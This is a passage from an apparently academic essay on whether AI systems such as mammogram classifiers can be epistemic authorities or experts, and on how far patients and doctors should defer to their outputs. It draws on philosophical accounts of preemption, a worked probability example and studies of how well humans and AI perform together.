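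Croce's work shows how one could support each premise. Denny's case supports the first. A mammogram classifier supports the second, because it associates patterns in images with later diagnoses but has no wider beliefs about how tumours grow that a finding could fit into. It also cannot appreciate that missing an aggressive cancer is worse than missing a slow one, although its developers can weight the errors accordingly. The classifier also supports the third premise, because a thorough expert pursues oddities that nobody asked about, while the classifier only returns scores. It resembles a thorough expert only in that it processes the last image of the day exactly as it did the first.

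Unlike Denny, who can answer only the questions on his list, the classifier can score images that nobody has seen before. But for every image it estimates the same thing, whether cancer is present. It is no help to a doctor who wants to know whether a cancer needs treatment at once, just as Denny would be no help with a question from another exam.

Ferrario and colleagues can hold this conclusion and still accept that the classifier is accurate and that hospitals should use it. *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, gives their view that AI systems, including large language models (the text-trained programs behind chatbots), can hold only "weak authority in certain contexts". They may mean "weak" as Zagzebski does. She calls an expert an authority only in a very weak sense because the expert and the layperson who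 defers to her may have no relationship. That sense would fit a classifier, which has no relationship with the women whose images it scores.

Ferrario and colleagues first released the work as a working paper in September 2023. In its abstract, they suggested that, given recent progress in language models, future AI systems might acquire a form of epistemic authority. The published abstract omits this suggestion. In both versions, they deny that AI systems can be experts.

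### The functional case for artificial authorities

Rico Hauswald argues that AI systems, like people, can be epistemic authorities in a straightforward sense. According to *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026), Hauswald begins with deference, since the things people defer to are usually authorities. He finds that people also defer to things that give no testimony or have no beliefs. Something without beliefs cannot be superior to us by having better ones. Hauswald therefore analyses authority in a way that requires neither testimony nor belief. On a functional account of this kind, authority depends on whether something is in a better position to provide reliable knowledge.

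Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems probably meet Jäger's definition. Systems for medical diagnosis and financial risk analysis already do work that people used to take to human authorities, and some do it more accurately. The gap between a system and its user can also resemble the gap between an expert and a layperson. Lange adds that both experts and AI systems can be hard for outsiders to follow, but this similarity adds little support to the argument, since a broken classifier is hard to follow too.

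Some definitions require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements, which might imply that no AI system is an authority. Lange thinks any definition that excludes AI systems is probably wrong, because he finds it so compelling that they already serve as epistemic authorities.

It is reasonable to give up a definition that excludes a clear case, but critics would deny that AI systems are one. Nobody disputes that people *treat* some of these systems as authorities, but people treat charlatans that way too. Lange can answer that a good classifier, unlike a charlatan, is reliable. But a good thermometer is also reliable, and it gives people a more accurate temperature reading than their skin does, so on a purely functional account it seems to be an authority on the temperature.

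Hauswald and Lange could accept this result, since authority is relative to a domain and the thermometer's domain is tiny. But "authority" would then mean little more than a source that is more reliable than the person using it. People have reason to take such a source seriously whether or not it is called an authority.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, object on different grounds. They argue that medicine's authority comes from its scientific method, which looks for causes and supports them with empirical evidence, whereas medical AI offers statistical correlations. They conclude that as long as medicine aims for both, AI should be one of the doctor's tools. This seems more convincing for treatment than for detection, because a biopsy can confirm a classifier's correct answer about whether a spot is cancer, however the classifier reached it. In Jäger's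 terms, the classifier could be an authority with respect to true belief but not with respect to understanding.

### Accountability

Mizrahi argued in 2025 that something nobody can hold accountable cannot be an authority. Koskinen sets a similar requirement for trust between scientists, but authority is not the same as trust. A lack of accountability does not make a classifier's scores less accurate, and Jäger's definition of authority does not mention accountability.

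A theory about what happens when one person tells another something could connect the two. On one theory, a radiologist's statement that there is a tumour is evidence, which the patient can weigh much as she would weigh a test result. Jäger contrasts this with theories on which the speaker also gives an assurance. The radiologist invites the patient to take his word for it, and if someone challenges her belief, she may refer the challenge to him. A classifier cannot accept that responsibility. Anyone who thinks that authorities work by giving assurances therefore has a reason to agree with Mizrahi, while anyone who thinks they work by providing evidence can agree with Hauswald.

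The evidential theory seems enough to explain why a patient should take a flag from a well-tested classifier seriously. It leaves out another thing she may want from an authority, somebody to go back to when the advice turns out to be wrong. The hospital can provide such a person whether or not the classifier has any authority of its own.

### Disputing the analogy with experts

Boisseau (2026) rejects the popular analogy between AI systems and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend it in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*. They say the analogy is meant to establish only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and that Boisseau's objections fail once this is clear. On this reading, a defender of the analogy could accept everything Ferrario and colleagues claim about expertise.

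Majszak and Sartori also regard AI as a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. If they are right, some AI systems might be experts, but anyone who calls them experts would still have to answer the argument about understanding.

Bell, in a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, would rather not argue over whether to call AI systems experts or authorities. On most accounts, testimony requires an intention to communicate, and Bell assumes that present AI systems have no intentions. On that assumption, they cannot testify, and they cannot be authorities if an authority is someone who informs us by testimony. Bell thinks that stretching these concepts to fit AI, as Hauswald does, does little to settle the questions people need to answer, such as when to rely on a system. He proposes modeling AI systems as testifiers instead.

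Bell bases the method on Mary Hesse's account of how scientists reason with analogies. One treats the system as if it were a human testifier, compares the two, and transfers a conclusion only if it depends on how they are alike. The woman with the flagged mammogram could ask how often the classifier has been right about women like her, as she might ask about an unfamiliar doctor, because both have records. It would not be useful to ask whether the classifier was covering for a colleague, because that concern applies only to the doctor.

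This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and it is a sensible way to decide how much weight to give a flag. It is less useful if the label "authority" has consequences. Suppose people have a special obligation to believe authorities, beyond their ordinary duty to follow the evidence. Even if we treated the classifier *as if* it were an authority, the patient still would not know whether she has that obligation.

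### Does authority require understanding?

Much of the dispute depends on whether authority requires understanding or whether only expertise does. Croce's examples suggest that someone can be an authority with very little understanding. The grandmother has only a vague idea of how fish breathe. Denny understands no physiology at all, but another candidate could sensibly take his word for an answer on the list, and Croce says Denny would be happy to help. If Denny can be an authority for that candidate, a classifier's lack of understanding does not prevent it from being an authority for a patient.

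Other conditions might exclude AI systems. In his paper on authority, Croce requires an authority to be more *conscientious* than the person she helps. He takes the term from Zagzebski, who uses it for a reflective disposition to use one's faculties as well as possible to get the truth. In his later paper on expertise, he requires her to be more *reliable*. The difference may hardly matter among people, since conscientious people tend to be more reliable, but it matters a great deal for a classifier, which can be more reliable than a radiologist without being conscientious at all.

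In both papers, an authority must also respond to the other person's needs. A mammogram classifier gives the same score whether the reader is a frightened patient or a senior consultant. The radiologist can make up for this by explaining what the score means, which is one reason to look for authority in the radiologist and the classifier together.

Someone who helps others *understand* a subject normally has to understand it herself, but there may be an exception. In another of Croce's examples, a boy thinks that boats float because fish hold them up. His grandmother asks why no fishermen come to catch all those fish, and whether fish hold him up when he swims. He works out for himself that his theory is wrong. Croce points out that the boy doesn't need to regard her as an authority to be helped in this way, because he ends up relying on his own reasoning. A chatbot that asked equally good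 questions could help him in the same way, whether or not it understood boats.

### Systems that explain and prove

The premise that AI systems lack an expert's abilities is easy to defend for a mammogram classifier, but harder for 2026 systems that explain their answers and write mathematical proofs that a separate program can check.

Proofs challenge the premise more strongly. Croce says that an expert can contribute to the progress of a field by giving true answers to disputed questions. A system that regularly proved new theorems would be doing this. Either it would have the understanding and abilities that the work is supposed to require, or the work would not require them. In one version of Croce's story, Denny memorises facts about the methods of algebra as well as its results but still cannot do research in it, so his case does not help defend the premise.

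A defender could say that mathematicians still choose the problems and judge which results are worth having, and that Croce means this judgement by significance. That reply is fair while it remains true, but Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect that future systems may generate and test hypotheses independently. They work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, so their employer has an interest in such systems. They think a system can produce justified outputs without understanding the truth if it tracks the truth reliably. They also want it to show "epistemically virtuous behaviors". This is a weaker demand than Croce's, because a system can behave as a curious person would without being curious.

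A checked proof also reduces the need for an authority. A mathematician who can follow the proof can judge the reasons for herself. Someone who cannot follow it can rely on the checking program, and on people who confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one. The case for AI expertise is therefore strongest in an area where people have least need to defer to the systems, and no comparable check exists for a system's reading of a mammogram.

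Explanations are weaker evidence of understanding. A language model can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it produced the answer, and Denny could have memorised explanations too. A better test is to change the question so that a memorised answer would not work. One could ask what would follow if the same spot had been visible two years earlier, which further finding would rule cancer out, and which of two possible mistakes would be worse. A system that did well on many such questions would show a good deal of breadth, depth and significance.

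The philosopher Michael Stuart sets a condition for pragmatic understanding that no test of this kind can check. On his account, a person must be responsible for having the relevant skills, and in science, developing those skills must deserve praise. When a model acquires a skill in training, the praise would seem to belong to its developers. People also owe many of their skills to teachers, but they had to practise and could have chosen not to.

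If expertise depends on performance, the argument against AI expertise applies to particular systems at a particular time, and it may already be out of date in parts of mathematics. Better performance will never refute the argument if expertise depends on responsibility. Ferrario and colleagues' wording fits both readings. They say that AI systems *do not* manifest the necessary abilities, which a better system might change, but also that it is *not possible* to give these systems genuine expertise. The second claim depends on something like Stuart's condition.

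The woman's classifier marks a spot and returns a score, but it gives no reason that anyone could question and no proof that anyone could check, so it is not an expert on either reading. It could still be an authority for her on the narrow question of whether her image deserves another look, if she knows about its record and the record is good enough.

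## What a source's superiority obliges us to believe

Suppose the woman with the flagged mammogram knows that the classifier has a good record. She still has to work out whether that record obliges her to accept the classifier's verdict outright or only to take it seriously along with everything else she knows. Her radiologist has a harder version of the problem, because he has examined the image himself and seen nothing.

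### From accuracy to obligation

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if a future system outperformed doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge in some area of medicine, doctors would be obliged to bring their own verdicts into line with it. They rely on an analogy with human experts. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MR scan should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more, is more reliable and makes better predictions. If a system surpasses the specialist in the same respects, the specialist should defer to it in the same way.

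They add that the obligation holds only if everything else is equal, and that it might be overridden by practical know-how that nobody can build into a system, or by a patient's possible right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis. Know-how could give a doctor a reason to think the system's verdict is false. A refusal could stop the doctor from using the system, but it would not make the verdict less likely to be true.

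The assumption that the system knows more than the doctor also matters. Bjerring and Busch cite a study of retinal scans in which a deep-learning system had an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. The gap shrank considerably when the clinicians could also see the patients' histories and notes. A reviewer of their paper suggested that a junior clinician, who may have less information, could be more strongly obliged to accept an output than a senior one. Bjerring and Busch set this aside by assuming that future systems will have more information than any human expert. The mammogram classifier does not fit that assumption, since it receives only an image.

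The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a much broader principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds humans in almost every intellectual task. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Principle of epistemic deference*, Bostrom holds that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. A serious difficulty in following this rule of thumb is that people would have to find out what the superintelligence believed, which might differ from what it told them. Because it might be lying, its superior knowledge would not by itself oblige anyone to believe what it said.

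### Replacing one's own reasons

*Preemption*, the strictest form of deference, means replacing one's own reasons with an authority's verdict instead of adding the verdict to them. The philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Jäger divides it into two demands. Someone who learns an authority's view should adopt it with the authority's degree of confidence, and should base the belief only on the fact that the authority holds it. Zagzebski adds that people do not have to ignore their own reasons. A radiologist who deferred in this way would still remember that the image had looked normal to him, but would be no less confident in the classifier's verdict because of it.

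Raz supports preemption with what philosophers now call the track-record argument. A woman has to decide whether to sell some shares, and all she knows about a financial expert is that the expert is more likely than she is to decide correctly. If she always follows the expert, her error rate falls to the expert's. If she sometimes follows her own opinion instead, she will make more mistakes than the expert, because in those cases she is relying on the less reliable judgment. She therefore does best by giving her own opinion no weight. Zagzebski thinks the argument works equally well for beliefs.

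Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but rejects this argument for it. The shareholder has only two options, since putting off the decision has the same result as keeping the shares. A believer can also suspend judgement. The authority is most likely to be wrong in the cases where she and the authority disagree. If she suspends judgement in some of those cases, she can end up with fewer false beliefs than the authority.

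Keren also objects that a source can be better than I am without being good. If Al knows that he is very likely to get a question wrong, and that Sue, a second-year student, is only slightly less likely to, he is not justified in believing whatever Sue thinks. Zagzebski acknowledges the problem, but Keren points out that she does not say what else a source needs. Bostrom's principle has the same weakness. A superintelligence could be better than any human at predicting events a century ahead and still usually be wrong.

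Keren's own argument for preemption is based on the nature of trust. Parents who trust a babysitter have a reason not to install cameras around the house, and someone who trusts a speaker has a reason not to weigh all the other evidence as a precaution. Keren holds that an authority also has the power to make it irresponsible for others to rely on their own weighing of the evidence. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, so people can lower their guard without dropping it completely, and that Keren has not shown when complete trust is rational.

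Keren's comparison fits thin trust quite well, but declining to look for more evidence is different from setting aside evidence one already has. The radiologist has already seen a normal-looking image, and he can take account of it without any extra effort.

### Adding the verdict to one's reasons

On the *total evidence view*, a person should treat an authority's verdict as one weighty reason and combine it with her own reasons. Defenders of the view, including Jäger, Katherine Dormandy and Jennifer Lackey, point out that authorities are not omniscient, so a layperson may have a good reason that the authority has never considered.

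Jäger takes an example from the philosopher Bocheński, who once trained as a pilot. His instructor asked him to plan a long flight, and after careful calculation he proposed a route at 9,500 feet. The instructor called this nonsense, said that 5,500 feet was enough and that he should take another route, and set off without explaining. Bocheński followed, and was probably right to, since he had to fly at some altitude and the instructor knew the route by heart. But the instructor had apparently not asked about his calculations, which may have been good. Bocheński could have gone along with the instructor without being certain that the instructor was right.

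Jäger argues in his earlier *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that preemption also gives strange results if the person and the authority already agree. A radiologist who has found a tumour, and then learns that an excellent colleague has found it too, would have to stop basing his belief on what he saw. Dormandy thinks people can reach the truth at least as well by using an authority's reason together with their own. Let *a* be the fact that an authority believes *p*, and let *r* be a further reason for *p*. She argues that if *a* and *r* are logically independent and neither makes the other less likely, then Pr(*p* | *a* and *r*) > Pr(*p* | *a*).

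Preemptionists answer that this may count the same evidence twice, since the authority has probably already taken *r* into account. Constantin and Grundmann develop this answer into a defence of limited preemption. They argue that a layperson who learns an authority's view typically gains reason to think that the authority has evaluated her evidence, and has done it better than she has. That would be an undercutting defeater for her own evaluation, so she should no longer rely on it directly.

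Constantin and Grundmann allow for cases where the layperson's method is as good as the authority's. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson cannot see it on a clear evening, she may weigh what she sees against the prediction. They explain this by holding that the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain. Jäger objects that this would be equally true if she *did* see the comet, so an astronomer would lose authority by being right. It seems simpler to accept that her observation counts as evidence either way.

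Critics of preemption disagree about how much of it to reject. Jäger and Dormandy accept preemption in some circumstances, for example when someone knows nothing about a subject and the authority is highly reliable. Lackey argues in *To preempt or not to preempt* that people should not adopt a general policy of either adding an authority's reasons to their own or replacing their own reasons with the authority's.

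### A worked example

A simple model shows how much the choice between the two views matters. Suppose a user and a system answer yes/no questions for which yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The user is right 70% of the time and the system 90%. Their errors are independent, so the user is just as likely to be wrong when the system is right as when it is wrong.

The user and the system agree in 66% of cases. Both are right in 63% (0.7 × 0.9) and both are wrong in 3% (0.3 × 0.1), so an answer they agree on is correct with probability 63/66, or about 95%. They disagree in the other 34%, made up of 27% where the system is right and 7% where the user is right. When they disagree, the system's answer is therefore correct with probability 27/34, or about 79%.

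| | Share of cases | Confidence in the system's answer, if the user weighs both opinions | Confidence, if the user preempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and system agree | 66% | 95% | 90% |
| User and system disagree | 34% | 79% | 90% |

Whether the user weighs or preempts, she should accept the system's answer every time, because it is more likely to be right than hers even when she disagrees. The two views differ only about how confident she should be. We can compare them by squaring the gap between her confidence in the answer and the truth, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average squared error is 0.090 if she preempts and 0.084 if she weighs. The improvement is small, but the difference between 95% and 79% confidence could decide whether a doctor orders another test.

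Keren recommends suspending judgement in some disagreements. In the model, if the user suspended judgement in every disagreement, she would hold a false belief in 3% of cases instead of 10%, but a true one in 63% instead of 90%. This would be worthwhile only if a false belief were nearly four times as bad as a true one is good.

Now suppose the user can identify a tenth of all cases in which she is right 95% of the time, perhaps because she knows those patients' histories. In the other cases she is still right 70% of the time, and the system is still right 90% of the time in both groups. If she uses her own judgement in that tenth and follows the system in the rest, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 90.5%. The track-record argument does not apply to her in those cases, because she is the better source.

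However, if she also relies on her own judgement in another tenth of cases, all of them ordinary, overall accuracy falls to 88.5%. Relying on herself gains five percentage points in a special case and loses twenty in an ordinary one, so mistaking one ordinary case for a special one cancels the benefit of correctly identifying four special ones. This is a practical argument for preemption, because a user who often thinks she has spotted an exception may do better by always following the system, even though an ideal reasoner would sometimes override it.

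These results assume that the user's errors are independent of the system's. Suppose instead that she is wrong whenever the system is, and in many other cases too. Then the system is always right when they disagree. When they agree, the answer is correct only 87.5% of the time, so agreement should make her slightly less confident than the system's 90% record alone would. If she instead agreed with the system 75% of the time whether it was right or wrong, her opinion would add nothing, and she should be 90% confident in its answer whether or not she agreed. This is roughly the situation Constantin and Grundmann describe, in which the authority has already used whatever the layperson has to go on.

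The model also assumes that the user knows both success rates, but people often overestimate their own. A user who believed she was right 95% of the time on every question would wrongly override the system in every disagreement.

Finally, the possible answers to a medical question are rarely equally likely. If one woman in a hundred had cancer, and the system were right 90% of the time both for women with cancer and for women without it, only about 8% of the women who tested positive would have cancer. A user who knows how rare the condition is needs to take that into account unless the system's output already does.

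### When to withhold deference

Lange applies the debate to AI and argues that three familiar objections to preemption become stronger. People already risk forgetting that human authorities have not considered everything. With an opaque system that has an excellent record, they may assume that its output accounts for their own reasons when it never had access to them. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes one possible result, in which clinicians reverse their own correct decisions because they see the system as an authority. This is a strong objection to telling people to preempt, but a weaker one to the principle itself, since a preemptionist can say that people should know which sources deserve such deference and on what questions.

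Another objection, from Lackey, is that people raised among extremists will choose extremists as their authorities, and that preemption gives them no way out. Jäger answers that extremists are not authorities in his sense, but admits that people still have the practical problem of choosing well. Lange thinks AI systems make this problem worse because they can shape what people see without anyone noticing, and because they show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn users of a mistake. The danger seems greater with a system that selects someone's news than with a mammogram classifier, which has no influence on what else the radiologist reads.

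Lange's remaining objection is that preemption asks people to abandon their own reasons and, with AI, gives them none in return. A doctor can partly reconstruct how a colleague reached a diagnosis, but not how a black box did. The problem is particularly serious for Keren, who thinks an authority cannot create reasons for a belief but can only let its own good reasons support other people's beliefs. A classifier may have no reasons to pass on. The user would have to rely on its track record instead, which is part of the evidence the user has to evaluate.

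Lange therefore proposes that a user should treat a system's output as a contributory reason, which she integrates with her own. He turns this into a rule. She should withhold or reconsider deference if:

1. the question lies outside the domain for which testers have validated the system;
2. evidence suggests that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors;
3. a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees; or
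4. she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but a default of deferring when no exception applies doesn't fit that view well. Suppose the user who is right 70% of the time disagrees with the system on an ordinary question. The system is working within its domain, nobody has found a bias, no other authority disagrees, and she knows of nothing the system failed to consider. Under the rule, she should defer. If deferring means being 90% confident in the system's answer, her own opinion has made no difference, which is preemption. On the total evidence view, she should be 79% confident in it. She could count her disagreement as new evidence, but then every disagreement would be an exception and there would be no default left.

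Lange could reply that deferring means only accepting the system's answer, and that she may still lower her confidence. This is the best reading, since he also writes about combining the two sets of reasons. But then the rule doesn't specify how confident she should be, which is where weighing and preempting differ in this example.

Lange's exceptions do not clearly separate him from preemptionists either. According to Jäger, Grundmann lets laypeople reject an authority's claim if other authorities disagree, if the authority has made a logical mistake, or if the claim has false implications in another field. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a version of preemption that permits disagreement only in a limited range of cases. Even Lange's exception for evidence the system did not consider may not set him apart, because Constantin and Grundmann's argument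 also seems not to apply if the authority has not evaluated the layperson's evidence. In practice, Lange's rule is close to preemption with well-chosen exceptions, which may be a good thing because misplaced overrides quickly cancel the gains from good ones.

Lange argues that the systems themselves should show sustained accuracy, undergo continuing checks and give users a way to notice when an exception applies. He thinks few current systems will easily meet this standard, although narrow medical imaging systems that have been through rigorous clinical trials come close.

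Wolkenstein (2024) suggests that fear of preemption may explain some of the mistrust people feel towards black-box medical algorithms. People who keep hearing that an algorithm is better than any doctor may feel under pressure to let its diagnosis replace everything else they believe. Wolkenstein admits that no survey evidence supports this explanation, but concludes that mistrust based on preemption is unjustified because preemption is false. Even if the explanation is right, the argument removes only one reason for mistrust, and a patient might also suspect that the developers trained the algorithm on people unlike her.

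Wolkenstein recommends a *healthy mistrust* that varies with the situation, rather than blind trust or blanket suspicion. A patient with no earlier opinion can fairly safely accept the output of a well-tested algorithm. If the output conflicts with other tests or her doctor's view, she should compare the sources' records, audits and data. If the output agrees with them, she can treat that as extra support. She should also ask for more evidence when more is at stake. Some safeguard should stay in place, which Wolkenstein thinks could be another algorithm as well as a person. However, two programs trained on the same images may well miss the same tumours.

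### Believing, acting, checking and staying competent

*Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what duties people might have towards superior sources if they reject preemption. It helps to separate what people should believe from what they should do, what they should check, and which skills they should keep.

An obligation to believe can come only from evidence. Keren explains the difference between belief and action with a traffic rule. A government can create a duty to drive on the left, but nobody can create a good reason to believe something just by announcing it. Similarly, a hospital can require its radiologists to send every image with a score of 10 to a consensus conference. They then have a duty to send it even if they are convinced the spot is harmless, but the rule gives them no reason to change their minds.

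A belief also does not settle what to do. In the German screening programme, most of the cases that went to the conference on the software's score alone were probably not cancer, but looking at them again was still worthwhile. A patient and her doctor might agree that she has a 7% chance of cancer but disagree about whether she should have a biopsy, because they weigh the harm of the needle against the harm of a missed tumour differently, and the software's accuracy gives it no authority over that choice.

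Distinguishing belief from action also reduces the conflict that most concerns Bjerring and Busch. They argue that a doctor who follows an opaque system will violate the ideals of patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together. They suggest that this might be a reason to drop the obligation to follow such a system. But the doctor can believe the system's output, tell the patient how often such outputs are right, and let her decide. Some conflict remains, because neither will know what in her image led the system to flag it, and she might have wanted to know that before deciding.

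The obligation to check comes from the difference between a system's general record and the case at hand. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, argue that official clearance, published results and adoption by a hospital are good grounds for trusting the people and institutions responsible for a system, but are not enough to justify relying on its output for an individual patient.

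Their example is IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor's review. In its main trial, it detected 87.2% of the people with disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The investigators had recruited more people at high risk, so the reliability of a negative result differs somewhat in a clinic with a different rate of disease. A doctor who receives a negative result does not have to repeat the diagnosis, but she should check that the program's good record applies to her clinic's rate of disease and to images of that quality.

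Hanhart and Zohar go further and claim that success rates across a population permit no inference about an individual. This seems too strong. If a patient resembles the people in the trial and nothing else sets her apart, the trial's rates are the best available estimate for her. A radiologist's reputation is also based on other patients' cases.

Hanhart and Zohar argue more convincingly that doctors should examine agreement with a system as carefully as disagreement. Agreement is good evidence that both are right only if the doctor and the system tend to make different mistakes. They point out that a system's errors often affect a whole group of patients that its developers underrepresented in the training data. If the doctor also has little experience of that group, the two may agree and both be wrong.

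The obligation to stay competent concerns future cases. Each decision to defer can be reasonable on its own, but years of deferring may leave a doctor unable to recognise when she should not. Lange argues that his account protects against this because users have to remain alert for exceptions. But if exceptions are rare, a doctor who follows his rule will accept most outputs and may not get enough practice.

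The evidence that Hanhart and Zohar report on loss of skill is mixed. In an observational study of colonoscopy, doctors found precancerous growths called adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before they began working with AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Differences between the patients or a trend over time could explain some of the fall. A prospective trial found no such decline after the AI system was withdrawn, but the inexperienced doctors, who had detected more with the system, did no better afterwards than they had before it was introduced. Hanhart and Zohar also worry about *never-skilling*, in which trainees who always have help do not acquire the skill.

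They propose that trainees should record their own reading before seeing the system's output. This takes the trainee a few more minutes, and the patient still benefits from both readings. A randomised comparison of doctors working with a language model on written cases found that they were about as accurate whether the model gave its assessment before or after theirs. The comparison did not involve images, but it suggests that trainees can practise making their own judgements without making the final decisions worse.

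### What patient and doctor owe

The discussion so far has assumed that the system is the superior source. If it is the hybrid agent instead, as Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue, the patient and the doctor have different obligations.

The patient may owe deference to the hybrid's verdict. Suppose the radiologist tells her that he went back to the marked spot, compared it with her earlier images and now thinks it is a harmless scar. His advice already takes the classifier's flag into account, so if she weighed the flag against it as a separate opinion, she would be counting the flag twice. But if he never looked again and is only repeating his first impression, the hybrid has not reached a verdict, and she still has two conflicting opinions to compare.

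She should not discard what she knows herself. If she remembers an injury to that part of her breast, she has a reason that neither the radiologist nor the classifier has considered. She does not have to judge its medical importance herself, because she can tell the radiologist, who can re-examine the image with the injury in mind. The classifier could not have used this information. If the hybrid can take a patient's reasons into account, she has less need to weigh them against its verdict herself, and deferring to it comes closer to believing on the total evidence.

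The doctor is part of the hybrid, so he cannot defer to it. He is obliged instead to use the system competently, which means giving its output the weight its record supports, looking for evidence that was not available to it, and staying good enough at reading images to notice an exception. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* reports a proposal to train doctors specifically in managing disagreements with AI, since they cannot ask an algorithm to justify its reasoning as they would ask a colleague. Competent use may sometimes mean accepting an output that the doctor cannot explain and would not have reached himself.

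The patient's obligation depends on how well the doctor meets his own. In the worked example, if the doctor relies on his own judgement only in the special tenth of cases, the hybrid's accuracy is 90.5%, and his patients do slightly better by following him than by following the system. If he also relies on it in an ordinary tenth, accuracy falls to 88.5%, and a patient who knew this would have better reason to believe the system's output than her doctor's advice.

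## Does a person using an AI system judge better than the system alone?

If accuracy is all that matters, a patient should prefer her doctor's verdict to the system's output only when the doctor improves on it. Paul Meehl studied a similar question in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), comparing clinicians' predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend after release, with those of simple formulas. In nearly all of the roughly 20 studies he reviewed, the formula did at least as well. Part of the reason is that formulas are consistent. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) point out in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* that the same person often gives different answers to the same question, and that removing this noise can make predictions much more accurate.

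Meehl did not think people should always follow a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows he has just broken his leg. The friend should overrule the formula. But people think they have found such exceptions far too often. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the later evidence in 1989 and concluded that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula usually did worse than the formula alone. One would expect this if a single mistaken override can cancel the benefit of several good ones.

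### The average pair

The best-known modern evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. The paper expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations to combine results from very different tasks.

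People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. So the AI usually helped the person, but an organisation that cared only about the measured result would usually have done better to use just the stronger of the two. *Complementarity*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either does alone, was not the normal result.

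The average combines kinds of task with very different results. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as a radiologist does in deciding whether to recall a patient, the person and the system together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. They did better than either alone, by 0.19, when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creative tasks, and that gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably was not.

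Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that shows this pattern across different tasks, with the same design and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81%, and people with the AI 90%.

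Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but they did not test it. If true, it would be a problem for the hybrid view, because the argument that people are obliged to rely on AI starts from cases where the system is more accurate than its user.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so the result might have been out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The gains were larger where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. However, people gained much less from the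 AI when they were better at the task than it was, so the encouraging result from the bird pictures may not carry over to newer systems.

AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the human checks on their work were small. Both analyses also compared the combination with whichever scored higher alone, the person or the system, which is slightly unfair to the combination. The higher score is sometimes higher because of luck, so it can overstate how good the person or system is. This could explain a small shortfall, but probably not one of half a standard deviation.

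### Radiologists with a chest X-ray program

Averages do not explain how a person can receive good advice and fail to benefit from it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The program, CheXpert, was published in 2019 and is now outdated, but the radiologists' mistakes are still instructive.

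The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Agarwal and colleagues varied whether the radiologists saw the program's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the program never received. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the experiment measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. It did not measure what happened to patients.

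The program alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a radiologist or program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the condition than to a randomly chosen case without it. The program's AUC was 0.85. When they statistically combined its output with the radiologists' unaided estimates, the AUC rose to 0.88. The radiologists' estimates therefore contained information that the program's output lacked.

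The radiologists who saw the program's output moved their estimates about 18% closer to it, but on average they were no more accurate, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The program's output made them more accurate when the program was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability or when the radiologist had already been confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong.

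Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(*L*) + *d* × log(own odds)

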